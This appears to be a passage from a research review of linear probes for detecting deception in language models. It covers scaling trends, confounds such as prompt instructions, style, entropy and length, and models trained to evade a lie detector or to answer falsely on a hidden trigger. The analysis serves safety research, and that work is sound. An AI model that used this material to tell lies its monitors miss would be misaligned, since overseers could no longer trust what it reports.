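All the averages are close to 0.5, but scores differ widely between test sets. On the questions where the model denies hazardous knowledge, all five probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both layers of Mistral, so the polynomial probe, like the linear ones, ranked lies below honest answers.

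There is little evidence for Moustafa and colleagues' claim that Truth2D is the clearest improvement among the structured probes. Its average gain is only 0.01, and they ran no significance tests. At the deeper layer of Mistral, it scored 0.61 on the gender-secret set, against 0.56 for logistic regression, but 0.80 on the convincing game, against 0.84. The polynomial probe's advantage on Gemma comes mostly from the denied-knowledge questions, where it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, and logistic regression scored 0.35.

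They also tried probes on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma. For logistic regression, average AUROC was slightly lower on these features than on the original activations, at 0.48 compared with 0.50. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, here drawn from a set of 131,072. A probe on the features might be expected to transfer better than one on the original activations if one of these directions corresponded closely to deception.

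The training data mattered much more than the kind of probe. On Mistral, the logistic probe that reads the token after the follow-up question averaged 0.41 when trained on DolusChat and 0.93 when trained on half of each test set. So a single direction per test set was enough for most of these lies.

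## How detection changes with model size

Most published comparisons find that probes detect deception better in larger or more capable models. If that held in general, monitoring would get easier as models improve. But larger models usually also store more facts, follow instructions more closely and have wider residual streams, and any of these could raise a probe's score even if the model represents honesty no more clearly.

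### From chance to 90% in the Qwen family

Boxo and colleagues probed Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters while the models argued for right and wrong exam answers. Probe accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B models, 70% to 80% for the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and above 90% for a 7B model that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of a larger reasoning model. For models below 3B, the caption of their layer plot gives accuracy only as under 70%.

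The reported correlation between accuracy and model size is strong, but nearly all of the rise happens below 7B parameters. The 7B and 14B models both reach about 80%, according to the plot caption, so doubling the size added little. Retraining the 7B model for reasoning raised its accuracy by about ten points without adding parameters.

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) compared 12 models and found that AUROC rises by about 5% for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of R = 0.81. The logarithm of model size therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.66). If the 12 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for R would run from 0.44 to 0.94. The uncertainty is probably greater, because models from the same family share much of their design and training data.

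### Thirty-one models and a capability index

Cooney and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 31 open-weight models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used their Varied Deception questions and tested four detectors:

- A response probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, averaging its score over the response.
- A follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer.
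- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and looks at how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each. It uses output probabilities instead of activations.
- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including any written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

The study compared balanced accuracy with models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and not with parameter count. The rank correlations for the four detectors were between 0.41 and 0.71, and all were statistically significant. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

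The judge, which reads only text, has the strongest trend. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is 0.71 for the judge and between 0.5 and 0.55 for each of the two probes. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, which are near the bottom of the index and don't reason in writing before they answer. It scored at least 0.74 on every other model. So part of its trend comes from more capable models writing down more of what they are doing.

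A capability index is also a poor substitute for size. Twenty of the 31 models have their parameter count in their name. Among these, the response probe's accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the index but only 0.29 with the parameter count, which is compatible with no relationship at all in a sample of 20. Some of the individual scores show why:

| Model | Capability index | Response probe | Follow-up probe |
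|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Qwen3.5 4B has an eighth of the parameters of Qwen3 32B, but both probes work better on it. Newer training seems to matter more than size here. Within the Qwen3 generation, the response probe improves up to 14B and then gets worse. Cooney and colleagues set each model's threshold to flag 1% of everyday responses, so the drop may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a worse ranking of responses.

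Despite the trend, probes aren't reliable detectors even on the most capable models tested. On Kimi K2.6, the model with the highest index, the response probe scored 0.84 and the follow-up probe 0.73. On GLM 5.1, another of the most capable models, the best single-layer probe reached 0.91 after what Cooney and colleagues call heavy optimisation. All of these results are for lies told on instruction, so they don't show whether the trend extends to models trained to lie.

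*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. According to Cooney and colleagues, it reports that Goldowsky-Dill-type probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This may mean that probes fail on more capable models, but the test covered only one model and used a different set of lies. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count, so we can't place the result on a size trend.

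### Lies that pass a detector after training

The widest range within one family comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Their headline result is that undetected deception falls from 34% to 14% between the smallest and the largest Llama. This is not a measure of probe accuracy. It describes how models behave after a training procedure in which a probe helps label the data:

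1. Fit a logistic probe to the residual stream at the middle layer, reading the last token of each response. The training examples come from DolusChat, which pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question.
2. Choose a threshold at which the probe flags a given share of the deceptive answers, between 60% and 99%.
3. Decide which answer in each pair to prefer. A simulated cheap labeller judges unflagged answers and falls for lies, while a simulated expert judges flagged answers and penalises lies.
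4. Fine-tune the model on the preferred answers, fit a reward model to the preferences, and train the model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a limit on how far its responses can drift.

The simulation gives a truthful answer a value of 1, an unflagged lie a value of 2 and a flagged lie a value of −1. The probability of preferring the lie is

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

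which is 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. The model can therefore gain from lying if it learns to tell lies that the probe misses.

Undetected deception is the share of all the trained model's responses to new prompts that GPT-4o judged deceptive and the probe did not flag. The drop from 34% to 14% is for the strictest setting, where the probe had caught 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data. The decline with size was statistically significant in both families when the probe caught at least 80% of those lies, and noisier when it caught fewer.

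After training, 34% of the 1B model's responses and 14% of the 405B model's were lies that the probe missed. It therefore missed at least those shares of each model's lies, whereas a probe that still caught 99% of lies would let through at most 1% of responses. The 99% was measured on lies in the dataset, but the trained model produces new lies after a process that rewards evasion. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained the probe on the trained models' activations and got about the same rates. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to have shifted the activations so that the original probe no longer works, and the new lies may simply be harder to detect.

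Some of the 34% may also be honest mistakes. A 1B model can misstate a fact from its prompt because it misread the prompt. If GPT-4o labeled such an answer deceptive, it would count as undetected deception, although the probe was right not to flag it. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, so the measured rate of undetected deception would fall with size even if larger models lied just as often.

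A better probe can contribute to the decline only by changing which lies it misses. It can't flag a larger share of the lies in the fine-tuning data, because the threshold fixes that share at 99% for every model. Fewer false alarms wouldn't matter either, because a truthful answer is worth 1 whether or not the probe flags it. The lie therefore wins in about 0.01 × 73% + 0.99 × 12%, or 12.5%, of the pairs at every size. The rest of the decline must come from what larger models learn from labels that favour the truth just as often.

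### False alarms when the training data don't match

Hollinsworth and colleagues evaluate the probe itself by its false positive rate, which they report falls as models grow when the share of lies caught is held fixed. They then replaced the probe's training data with either Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark or 612 simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark, and again tested the probe on DolusChat. The table shows the share of honest answers flagged when the probe catches 90% of lies, and the d′ that would produce that share in the two-Gaussian model.

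| Probe trained on | Llama 70B: honest answers flagged | d′ | Qwen 32B: honest answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 4.0 | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| Better of the two other datasets | 3.7% | 3.1 | 43% | 1.5 |
| Worse of the two other datasets | 14% | 2.4 | 67% | 0.8 |

The probe trained on other data let through about as little deception as the original, because its threshold still caught the same share of lies. But to do this it flagged far more honest answers, which sends more work to the expensive labeller. For Qwen, the false positive rate approached 100% at the strictest thresholds. The table doesn't show an effect of size, because the two models come from different families. In both models, changing the training data lowered the probe's d′ by at least 0.9.

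A mismatch in who wrote the text had a similar effect. People and other models wrote the original DolusChat answers. When the researchers trained a probe on those answers but fine-tuned the 8B Llama on answers it had written itself, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a high share of the deceptive ones. Training the probe on the model's own answers as well reduced these false alarms.

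False alarms matter even more in a version of the procedure that drops the expert and rejects every flagged answer. With matched data, this version worked about as well as the full one, but if the probe flagged half of the honest answers, it would train the model to avoid those answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that every lie in DolusChat contradicts something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could do better than a probe.

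Their use of the middle layer at every size could also create a trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied whether probes can detect that a model recognises a test. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer for this moved earlier as the models grew. If the best layer for detecting deception also moves, a middle-layer probe could get better or worse with size even if the best possible probe stays equally good. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by using validation data to choose a layer for each model.

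### When a task is too easy to show a trend

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that detection barely changed with model size. The best probe on its factual questions already had an AUROC of 0.999 on the 1B Gemma 3 model, and probes on the larger models scored about the same. In the study by Boxo and colleagues, however, a probe on a 1.5B model did no better than chance. The results probably differ because the Gemma task is much easier, since the system prompt alone determines its label.

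An AUROC of 0.999 leaves no room for a trend. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters always adds 0.5 to d′, on a hard task and on an easy one:

| Parameters | Hard task: d′ | AUROC | Easy task: d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 10 billion | 1.0 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 0.999 |
| 100 billion | 1.5 | 0.86 | 5.0 | 1.000 |

The separation grows equally in both tasks, but the growth is visible only in the hard one. The Gemma test set had 400 examples, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four models overlap, so the results are compatible with a large improvement in d′ or with none. Trends are also difficult to detect when a task is too hard. For example, if d′ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.56, a difference of about one standard error with 400 examples.

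Nordby, Pais and Parrack report a 5% gain in AUROC per tenfold increase in model size, which is hard to interpret without the starting AUROC. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 takes an increase of 0.28 in d′, but going from 0.94 to 0.99 takes 1.09. The trend also can't continue as a straight line, because a probe at 0.90 would reach the maximum of 1 after roughly two more tenfold increases.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* claims one effect of model size on these questions. It measures the probe's advantage by subtracting the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the text of the response from the AUROC of the probe. This advantage grows from 0.442 at 1B to 0.522 at 27B, and the paper infers that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from the surface of the text. But the probe's AUROC was close to the maximum of 1 at every size, so the advantage grew only because the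 text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.557 to 0.478, from slightly better than guessing to slightly worse. The paper acknowledges that a text score below 0.5 inflates the advantage at the two larger sizes. The drop of 0.08 in the text score is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence that the text changes with model size and doesn't show that the activations do.

### What else grows with size

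The trend in Qwen could also arise because larger models have more accurate beliefs. Even a perfect detector of disbelief can match the labels only as often as the model's beliefs match the answer key. If that rate rose from 60% in a small model to 80% in a large one, the detector's accuracy would rise with it, even if both models represented disbelief equally clearly. But inaccurate beliefs don't easily explain the chance result at 1.5B, because such a detector would score 50% only if the model's beliefs were unrelated to the answer key.

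Knowledge also can't fully explain the trend across 31 models, because Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the tested model had answered correctly. This filter probably leaves weaker models with easier questions, which should, if anything, help the probes on those models.

Larger models may also be better at deceiving when told to. Boxo and colleagues classified 66.5% of Qwen 1.5B's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of Qwen 14B's. If these are shares of the arguments for wrong answers, and the remaining arguments were wrongly labeled deceptive, a perfect detector of actual deception would have an accuracy of (100% + 66.5%)/2 = 83% on the small model and 90% on the large one. The gap would be smaller for a weaker detector, so the wrong labels could account for about six points of improvement at most, while the probes improved by 20 to 30 points. Boxo and colleagues also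 filtered out arguments that failed to follow the instructions, which should have reduced the effect further.

They suggest that the width of the residual stream is a key factor. Width increases along with everything else across the four Qwen sizes, but two comparisons count against it as the main explanation. The ordinary 7B model and the version DeepSeek retrained both have 3,584 coordinates, yet probes are about ten points more accurate on the retrained version. Gemma 3 1B is narrower than Qwen 1.5B, with 1,152 coordinates compared with 1,536, yet a probe on it reached 0.999 on an easier label.

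The remaining possibility is that larger models represent honesty more distinctly, so that the same lie about the same known fact moves the activations further relative to the noise. The existing results are consistent with this, but none of these studies isolates the effect. The results are also consistent with better training, rather than size, making the representation more distinct. That would explain the gains from reasoning training at 7B and from a newer model generation at 4B.

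### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations with models of several sizes from each of two generations of one family, so that size and capability vary separately, as they do for Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 4B. To control for knowledge, they would keep only questions that every model answers correctly under several neutral phrasings. To control for obedience, they would keep only responses in which the model gave a false answer, and draw the same number of examples for each model. The task would have to be hard enough that no probe scores near the maximum.

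Projecting every model's activations onto the same number of random directions before fitting the probe would control for width. If the signal and the noise are spread evenly over p coordinates, keeping k random directions multiplies d′ by about √(k/p). Cutting Qwen 14B from 5,120 dimensions to the 1,536 of Qwen 1.5B would then lower d′ from 1.68 to 0.92 and accuracy from 80% to 68%, still well above the smaller model's chance-level accuracy. If the larger model's accuracy instead fell to the smaller model's level, width would explain the difference.

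Models of different sizes also write different text, and a large model's lies may be easier to recognise from their wording. The researchers could replay every model's responses through every other model and fit a probe for each combination of writer and reader. If accuracy rises with the size of the reader while the text stays the same, larger models represent something about the text more clearly. If it rises only with the size of the writer, the increase comes from differences in the text. But reading another model's lie isn't the same as lying, and the false alarms at FAR.AI show that probes can be sensitive to where a response came from. The main test of deception would therefore have to be the combinations in which a model reads its own responses.

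If probes still detected deception better in larger models with all of these controls, that would be good evidence that larger models represent honesty more distinctly. If instead probes worked better on the newer generation at every size, the advantage would come from training.

### Direction counts relative to width

The growth in the number of directions that INLP removes might suggest that larger models represent deception in a more complex way. Boxo and colleagues expect probes on more capable models to reveal "an expanding pattern of relevant directions". But a wider residual stream has more directions to remove. The widths in this table come from the configuration files that Qwen published with its models:

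| Model | Width | INLP rounds until chance | Rounds as a share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2,048 | about 20 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3,584 | nearly 100 | 2.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | nearly 100 | 2.0% |

From the 3B to the 14B model, the number of directions grows fivefold and the width grows by a factor of 2.5, so the number of directions relative to width doubles. From the 7B to the 14B model, the number of directions stays about the same, and its ratio to width falls by 30%. The model with reasoning training has the highest ratio, although it isn't the largest model.

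The number of rounds also depends on the probe's initial accuracy, because a more accurate probe has to lose more accuracy before the researchers stop. Suppose each round lowers d′ by 5% in every model and the researchers stop when accuracy reaches 55%. Probes that start at 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy would then take about 28, 37 and 45 rounds. These are roughly the starting accuracies for the 3B, 14B and DeepSeek 7B models, if the 3B probe was near the top of its reported range. If this effect and the effect of width multiply, a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 of the original fivefold difference remains unexplained.

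That remainder is weak evidence of greater complexity, since unequal noise and small training sets can each add rounds even when the classes differ only by a single shift in their means. The Gemma results don't show larger models spreading the signal over more directions either. Five principal components gave a higher AUROC in the 27B model than in the 1B model, although five is 0.4% of the smaller model's width and 0.1% of the larger one's. If the larger model spread the signal over more directions of similar importance, five components should have captured less of it.

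### Better detection within a kind, worse across kinds

Probe accuracy can also rise with model size while different kinds of deception become less alike inside the model. Suppose fabrications and omissions each shift a small model's activations by 2 standard deviations, in directions 30° apart. In a larger model, each shifts them by 4 standard deviations, in directions 100° apart. The AUROC of a probe trained on fabrications rises from 0.92 to 0.998 when tested on fabrications, but falls from 0.89 to 0.31 when tested on omissions. Each kind of deception has a single direction in both models.

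*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* claims that kinds of deception become "increasingly disjoint" with scale in Gemma 3. It bases this partly on the gap in AUROC between probes tested on the kind of deception they were trained on and probes refitted at the best layer for another kind and tested on that kind. The gap grows from 0.336 at 12B to 0.425 at 27B.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the study's transfer tests at all four sizes don't show a steady one. The average AUROC over the six pairs of different datasets rose slightly from 0.53 at 1B to 0.55 at 4B and 0.58 at 12B, then fell to 0.42 at 27B. Most of that drop comes from the two tests on the MASK set, where AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.147 for one probe and from 0.433 to 0.222 for the other between 12B and 27B. The average over the other four tests barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.53. An AUROC of 0.147 means the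 probe usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so in the 27B model the two kinds of deception are closer to opposite than to unrelated along that probe's direction.

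## Whether probes detect deception or something that accompanies it

The probe that scored 0.147 on the MASK set in the 27B Gemma model had an AUROC of 1.000 on new factual questions like those in its training set. It may be detecting something other than deception, because the deceptive responses to those questions also follow a different system prompt from the honest ones, often have a different tone and usually give a different answer. A probe can score well by using any of these differences. To find out which one it uses, researchers have to test it on examples where deception and the other differences no longer occur together.

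### The lie or the instruction to lie

The models in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* often told the truth when instructed to lie, so a probe's response to lying can be separated from its response to the instruction. For example, when told to answer falsely about which mammal builds a lodge, the 4B model still wrote about beavers. The study split its 400 test responses by whether the model avoided the correct answer under the deceptive prompt, and calculated an AUROC for each group.

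| Model | Answer under the deceptive prompt | Responses | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | false | 241 | 0.998 | 0.994–1.000 |
| 4B | correct | 159 | 0.999 | 0.997–1.000 |
| 27B | false | 247 | 1.000 | 1.000–1.000 |
| 27B | correct | 153 | 0.998 | 0.995–1.000 |

The groups add up to the whole test set, so each must also contain honest responses, presumably to the same questions. The probes had an AUROC of almost 1 on the group where the model answered correctly even under the deceptive prompt. That group contains no lies, so a probe that detected lies should have scored about 0.5.

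The study identified correct answers with a text search, so some of them may be lies that mention the right answer. But nearly all of them would have to be lies for a lie-detecting probe to reach an AUROC of 0.999. If a share q of them were truthful and the probe ranked those at random against the honest answers, its AUROC could be at most 1 − q/2, so q could be at most 0.2%.

These probes don't detect whether the model lied. They may detect the instruction, or an intention to deceive that the instruction produces. The study considers both and interprets the equal scores as favouring the instruction. This seems right, because the instruction is present whatever the model answers. An intention would explain the equal scores only if the model still intended to deceive at the last token of a truthful answer. That could happen if it tried to mislead and failed, but it's an extra assumption.

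*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested a probe on responses that contained no lies. In its game, a model knows a secret value and has to decide whether to reveal it. Jayabahu combined honest or deceptive instructions with inserted replies that didn't mention the value, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted the same true sentence after both of their instructions. The probe still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when both the trials and the wording of the instructions were new.

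Jayabahu also tested whether such probes can tell obedience from disobedience when the model writes its own answers. Among responses to deceptive instructions, the final-layer probe detected lies with an AUROC of 0.607 on one held-out wording and 0.080 on another. Only these two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers.

A dataset can settle this question only if the instruction and the lie come apart often enough. Suppose half of the examples have an honest instruction, under which the model lies at a rate d₀, and half have a deceptive one, under which it lies at a rate d₁. The two labels then agree on a share

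γ = ½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of the examples. In the 4B Gemma model, 59.2% of the answers under the deceptive prompt avoided the correct answer. If the model never lied under the honest prompt, γ is 0.80, and a fifth of the examples can distinguish the two readings. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B lied every time it was told to and never otherwise. This makes γ equal to 1, so no analysis of those responses could separate them. At γ = 0.95, it takes 500 responses to get 25 disagreements. Better instruction-following therefore makes the problem worse, and larger models usually follow instructions better.

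Comparing honest and deceptive responses to the same prompt ensures that a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the prompt. *Confidently Deceptive* shows how much this can matter, though it used a model's own reports instead of a probe. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B how firmly it could defend each answer and treated low commitment as a sign of deception. On a benchmark of scenarios with conflicting incentives, the AUROC was 0.732 under prompts that didn't ask for a false answer and 0.793 when the researchers pooled these with prompts that did. Part of the pooled score probably comes from recognising the prompt.

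Some evidence also suggests that probes detect more than an instruction to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on paired instructions, but it also separated honest from deceptive reports of insider trading almost perfectly, even though no prompt had told Llama to lie. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive, but the reports also differed visibly in whether they disclosed the tip.

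A probe that detects only instructions could still have some use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can contribute to an audit even if they detect something correlated with lying, from a "strong hope" that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. An instruction detector might fulfil the weak hope by flagging a model that someone has secretly told to deceive its users, but it can't fulfil the strong one because a model with a hidden goal may deceive without any instruction.

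### Writing style

An instruction to lie can also change how a model writes. In the examples from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, honest answers are mostly plain, while several false ones are more enthusiastic and contain words like "Absolutely!". The study tested whether its probes depended on such differences by adding a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate," to both the honest and the deceptive prompts. The models produced 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each of eight styles, and the study measured how well probes trained on ordinary responses could tell them apart.

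| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

A style can't lower the AUROC just by shifting every activation equally, because that adds the same amount to every honest and deceptive score. Extra noise along the probe's direction can lower it, but in the two-Gaussian model the standard deviation would have to grow about fiftyfold to bring an AUROC of 0.993 down to 0.52. More likely, the gap between the honest and deceptive means had almost disappeared along that direction.

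The instruction to lie was still in every deceptive prompt. A probe that detected this instruction regardless of context should have kept working, so the 27B probe must have relied on something less stable, perhaps the tone that the instruction normally produces or a trace of the instruction that changes when a second instruction follows.

According to the study, the probe's performance varies with model size because larger models adopt a style more completely and so overwrite the cues that the probe uses. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B. But the 1B model reportedly follows style instructions poorly, so under this explanation its probe should have been the most robust, and it did worse than the 4B probe.

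The study then trained probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary responses plus responses in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four styles. The table compares these style-augmented probes with ordinary probes, which the study scored in both experiments.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles, 4B | Same, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
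| Ordinary, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Style-augmented, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery at 27B occurred without augmentation, although the study concludes from that recovery that the loss of robustness in larger models is entirely an artefact of narrow training data. The ordinary probe, trained without styled responses, already achieved 0.436 of the total 0.498 rise in AUROC and about two thirds of the rise in d′. The ordinary probes on the two models also scored almost the same in the second experiment, so the larger model's disadvantage had disappeared without augmentation.

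The study attributes the difference at 27B to a switch from layer 27 to layer 34, made while training the augmented probe. If the new layer was chosen by its score on styled responses, the ordinary probe benefited from them indirectly. Both layers give nearly perfect scores on ordinary responses, so those scores can't be used to predict which layer will be robust. The study doesn't explain why the ordinary 4B probe also improved, for example from 0.542 to 0.993 on the robotic style. Without an explanation, it's hard to say how much of the original drop came from the training data.

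Augmentation still raised the AUROC at 27B on sarcastic responses, the hardest unseen style, from 0.793 to 0.932. A cue such as an enthusiastic opening is less useful in training if it disappears when the model writes like a robot, so the probe has to give more weight to differences that persist across styles. One of these is the instruction itself, since every styled pair contrasts a prompt to answer honestly with a prompt to answer falsely. The study acknowledges that its augmented probes may have learned a more robust way of recognising the prompt.

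Varying the instructions, as Cooney and colleagues do in Varied Deception, prevents a probe from relying on any one phrase. But the probe could still detect that a prompt calls for a lie, because all the lie-inducing prompts have that in common.

### What the text alone gives away

If a probe works by detecting the wording of a response, a classifier that sees only the text should do about as well. Researchers therefore train a text-only baseline and subtract its AUROC from the probe's. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim use this difference to benchmark deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites their work as finding only modest advantages from access to a model's internals.

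That study's own baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a response and give more weight to words that few other responses contain. Its AUROCs were all close to 0.5, which is chance level, but those below 0.5 inflate the probe's gain over the baseline for the two larger models. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 and a text classifier has 0.2, the gain is 0.7, but reversing the classifier's ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.8 and cut the gain to 0.1. If the low score is only noise, the probe should be compared with 0.5 instead, which lowers the gain for the 27B Gemma model from 0.522 to 0.500.

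The way researchers split the data can also push a text classifier below chance. Each question in this dataset has an honest and a deceptive answer. If only the honest answer about chlorophyll is in the training set, words from that question become evidence of honesty, and the classifier will tend to rank the deceptive answer too low. The study seems to have separated some pairs, because the group sizes in its comparison of false and correct answers are all odd, and keeping both answers to each question together would make them even. Putting all the answers to a question on the same side of the split removes this effect.

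A baseline close to chance is also some evidence against the view that these probes rely on style. If lying changes the tone enough for a probe to reach 0.999, word counts should reflect some of that change. The separated pairs may have hidden it, or it may be in word order and punctuation, which word counts mostly ignore. A language model that reads the responses would be a better test.

The judge Cooney and colleagues use is closer to this. It rates its confidence from 0 to 10 and calls a response a lie at 8 or above, a threshold the researchers set without tuning. On Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't reason in writing, their response probe beat the judge by more than 0.2 in balanced accuracy. With this model, the judge often has only a false answer as evidence, which could be an honest mistake.

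However, the probe had an advantage over the judge, which couldn't see the system prompt. Activations can carry information about that prompt to every later token, so the probe's gain over a response-only baseline reflects access to both the model's internal state and its instructions. A second baseline that reads the full prompt would show how much the instructions contribute. On the factual questions in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, such a baseline could score 1.000 without using the response, because the prompt determines the label.

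Probes should also be compared with asking the model directly. *Confidently Deceptive* had models report how likely each of their answers was to be correct. Under prompts that didn't request a falsehood, a low reported probability detected deception with an AUROC of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks for Qwen3-32B, and 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Another language model assigned the deception labels after reading the reasoning and the answer. Asking the model doesn't require access to its activations, so a probe has to perform better to justify the extra access.

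Asking models how likely their answers were to be correct failed to expose false answers in some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely when an irrelevant trigger appeared. One of these models, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, gave its false answers an average probability of 0.87 of being correct, and the AUROC of its reports was near chance. If the model disbelieved its answers, a probe that worked on it would provide information that its own reports can't. However, *Confidently Deceptive* says the model behaves as though it believed them.

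### Entropy

Lying might also make a model less certain about what to write next. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites a 2024 workshop paper by Dombrowski and Corlouer, which found that models' next-token distributions have higher entropy when they lie. Entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. A probe that detected entropy could separate lies from honest answers without detecting deception.

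The study estimates the entropy at each probe's layer with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation as if no layers remained. It then removes entropy from the activations by residualisation. The usual form of this is

h′ = h − β(H − H̄), with β = cov(h, H) / var(H)

where H̄ is the average entropy. This subtracts the part of each coordinate that a linear function of entropy predicts. If the probe mainly detected entropy, it should do much worse on what remains.

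Across four models and three datasets, AUROC dropped by at most 0.0038, far below the 0.10 drop that was the study's preset criterion for supporting the entropy explanation. The drop in AUROC understates the change because the scores were close to 1. A fall from 0.9990 to 0.9952 lowers d′ from 4.4 to 3.7, but d′ would have had to fall to about 1.8 to meet the criterion.

The largest difference in average entropy between honest and deceptive responses was 0.98 standard deviations, on the MASK set in the 1B model. In the two-Gaussian model, entropy alone would give an AUROC of 0.76 there, while the probe had 0.9999. On the factual questions, deceptive responses had higher average entropy than honest ones in the two smaller models but lower entropy in the two larger ones. So entropy isn't the main signal, at least as measured at one token. The probe might still detect another form of uncertainty,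 such as uncertainty over the whole response, which this test doesn't rule out.

### Length

Response length is a more serious problem in *Confidently Deceptive*. The researchers first trained a probe on Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B while these models judged whether a finished response was deceptive, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. They then looked for the same direction while the models were writing, using activations averaged over the response. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive response to the same scenario, the probe scored the deceptive one higher in 66% to 69% of pairs.

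The probe did modestly better than a 50% baseline, but no better than a random direction might. The researchers tried 100 random directions, ignoring whether each one ranked the responses in the right order or in reverse. The 95th percentile score was 73% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-OSS.

Random directions can do this well because a few components dominate the averaged activations, and the largest one tracks response length. Suppose each averaged activation is roughly ℓg plus a much smaller remainder, where ℓ is the length of the response and g is a fixed vector. The score along a random direction r is then approximately (r·g)ℓ, so it ranks responses by length, in ascending or descending order depending on the sign of r·g. If the deceptive response is shorter in 80% of pairs, most random directions will score it higher in either about 80% or about 20% of pairs. Each of these directions would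 look informative against the usual baseline of 50%.

The researchers also tested the probes on pairs in which both responses were deceptive or neither was, but only one came from a prompt that asked for a false answer. For GPT-OSS, the probe scored that response higher in 67% to 70% of pairs, about as often as it had scored the deceptive response higher in the earlier comparison. The prompt alone therefore affected the score about as much as deception did. The researchers conclude that their probes provide no evidence that the models represent their own deception while writing.

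Probes on averaged activations don't necessarily detect length. Researchers can check by comparing responses of similar length, or by residualising length in the same way as entropy. They can also compare the probe with random directions after rescaling the activations so that no component dominates. *Confidently Deceptive* suggests this last test but couldn't include it because the necessary activations weren't stored.

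### The answer the task expects

Truth probes have a related problem, which can arise even if no training example involves deception. Suppose researchers train a probe only on situations in which the model is supposed to be honest, and label each example with the true answer. The true answer is then always also the answer the task calls for, so the probe may learn to detect either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

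In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt says whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. If the flag is 1, the labels are:

| Speaker | True value | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
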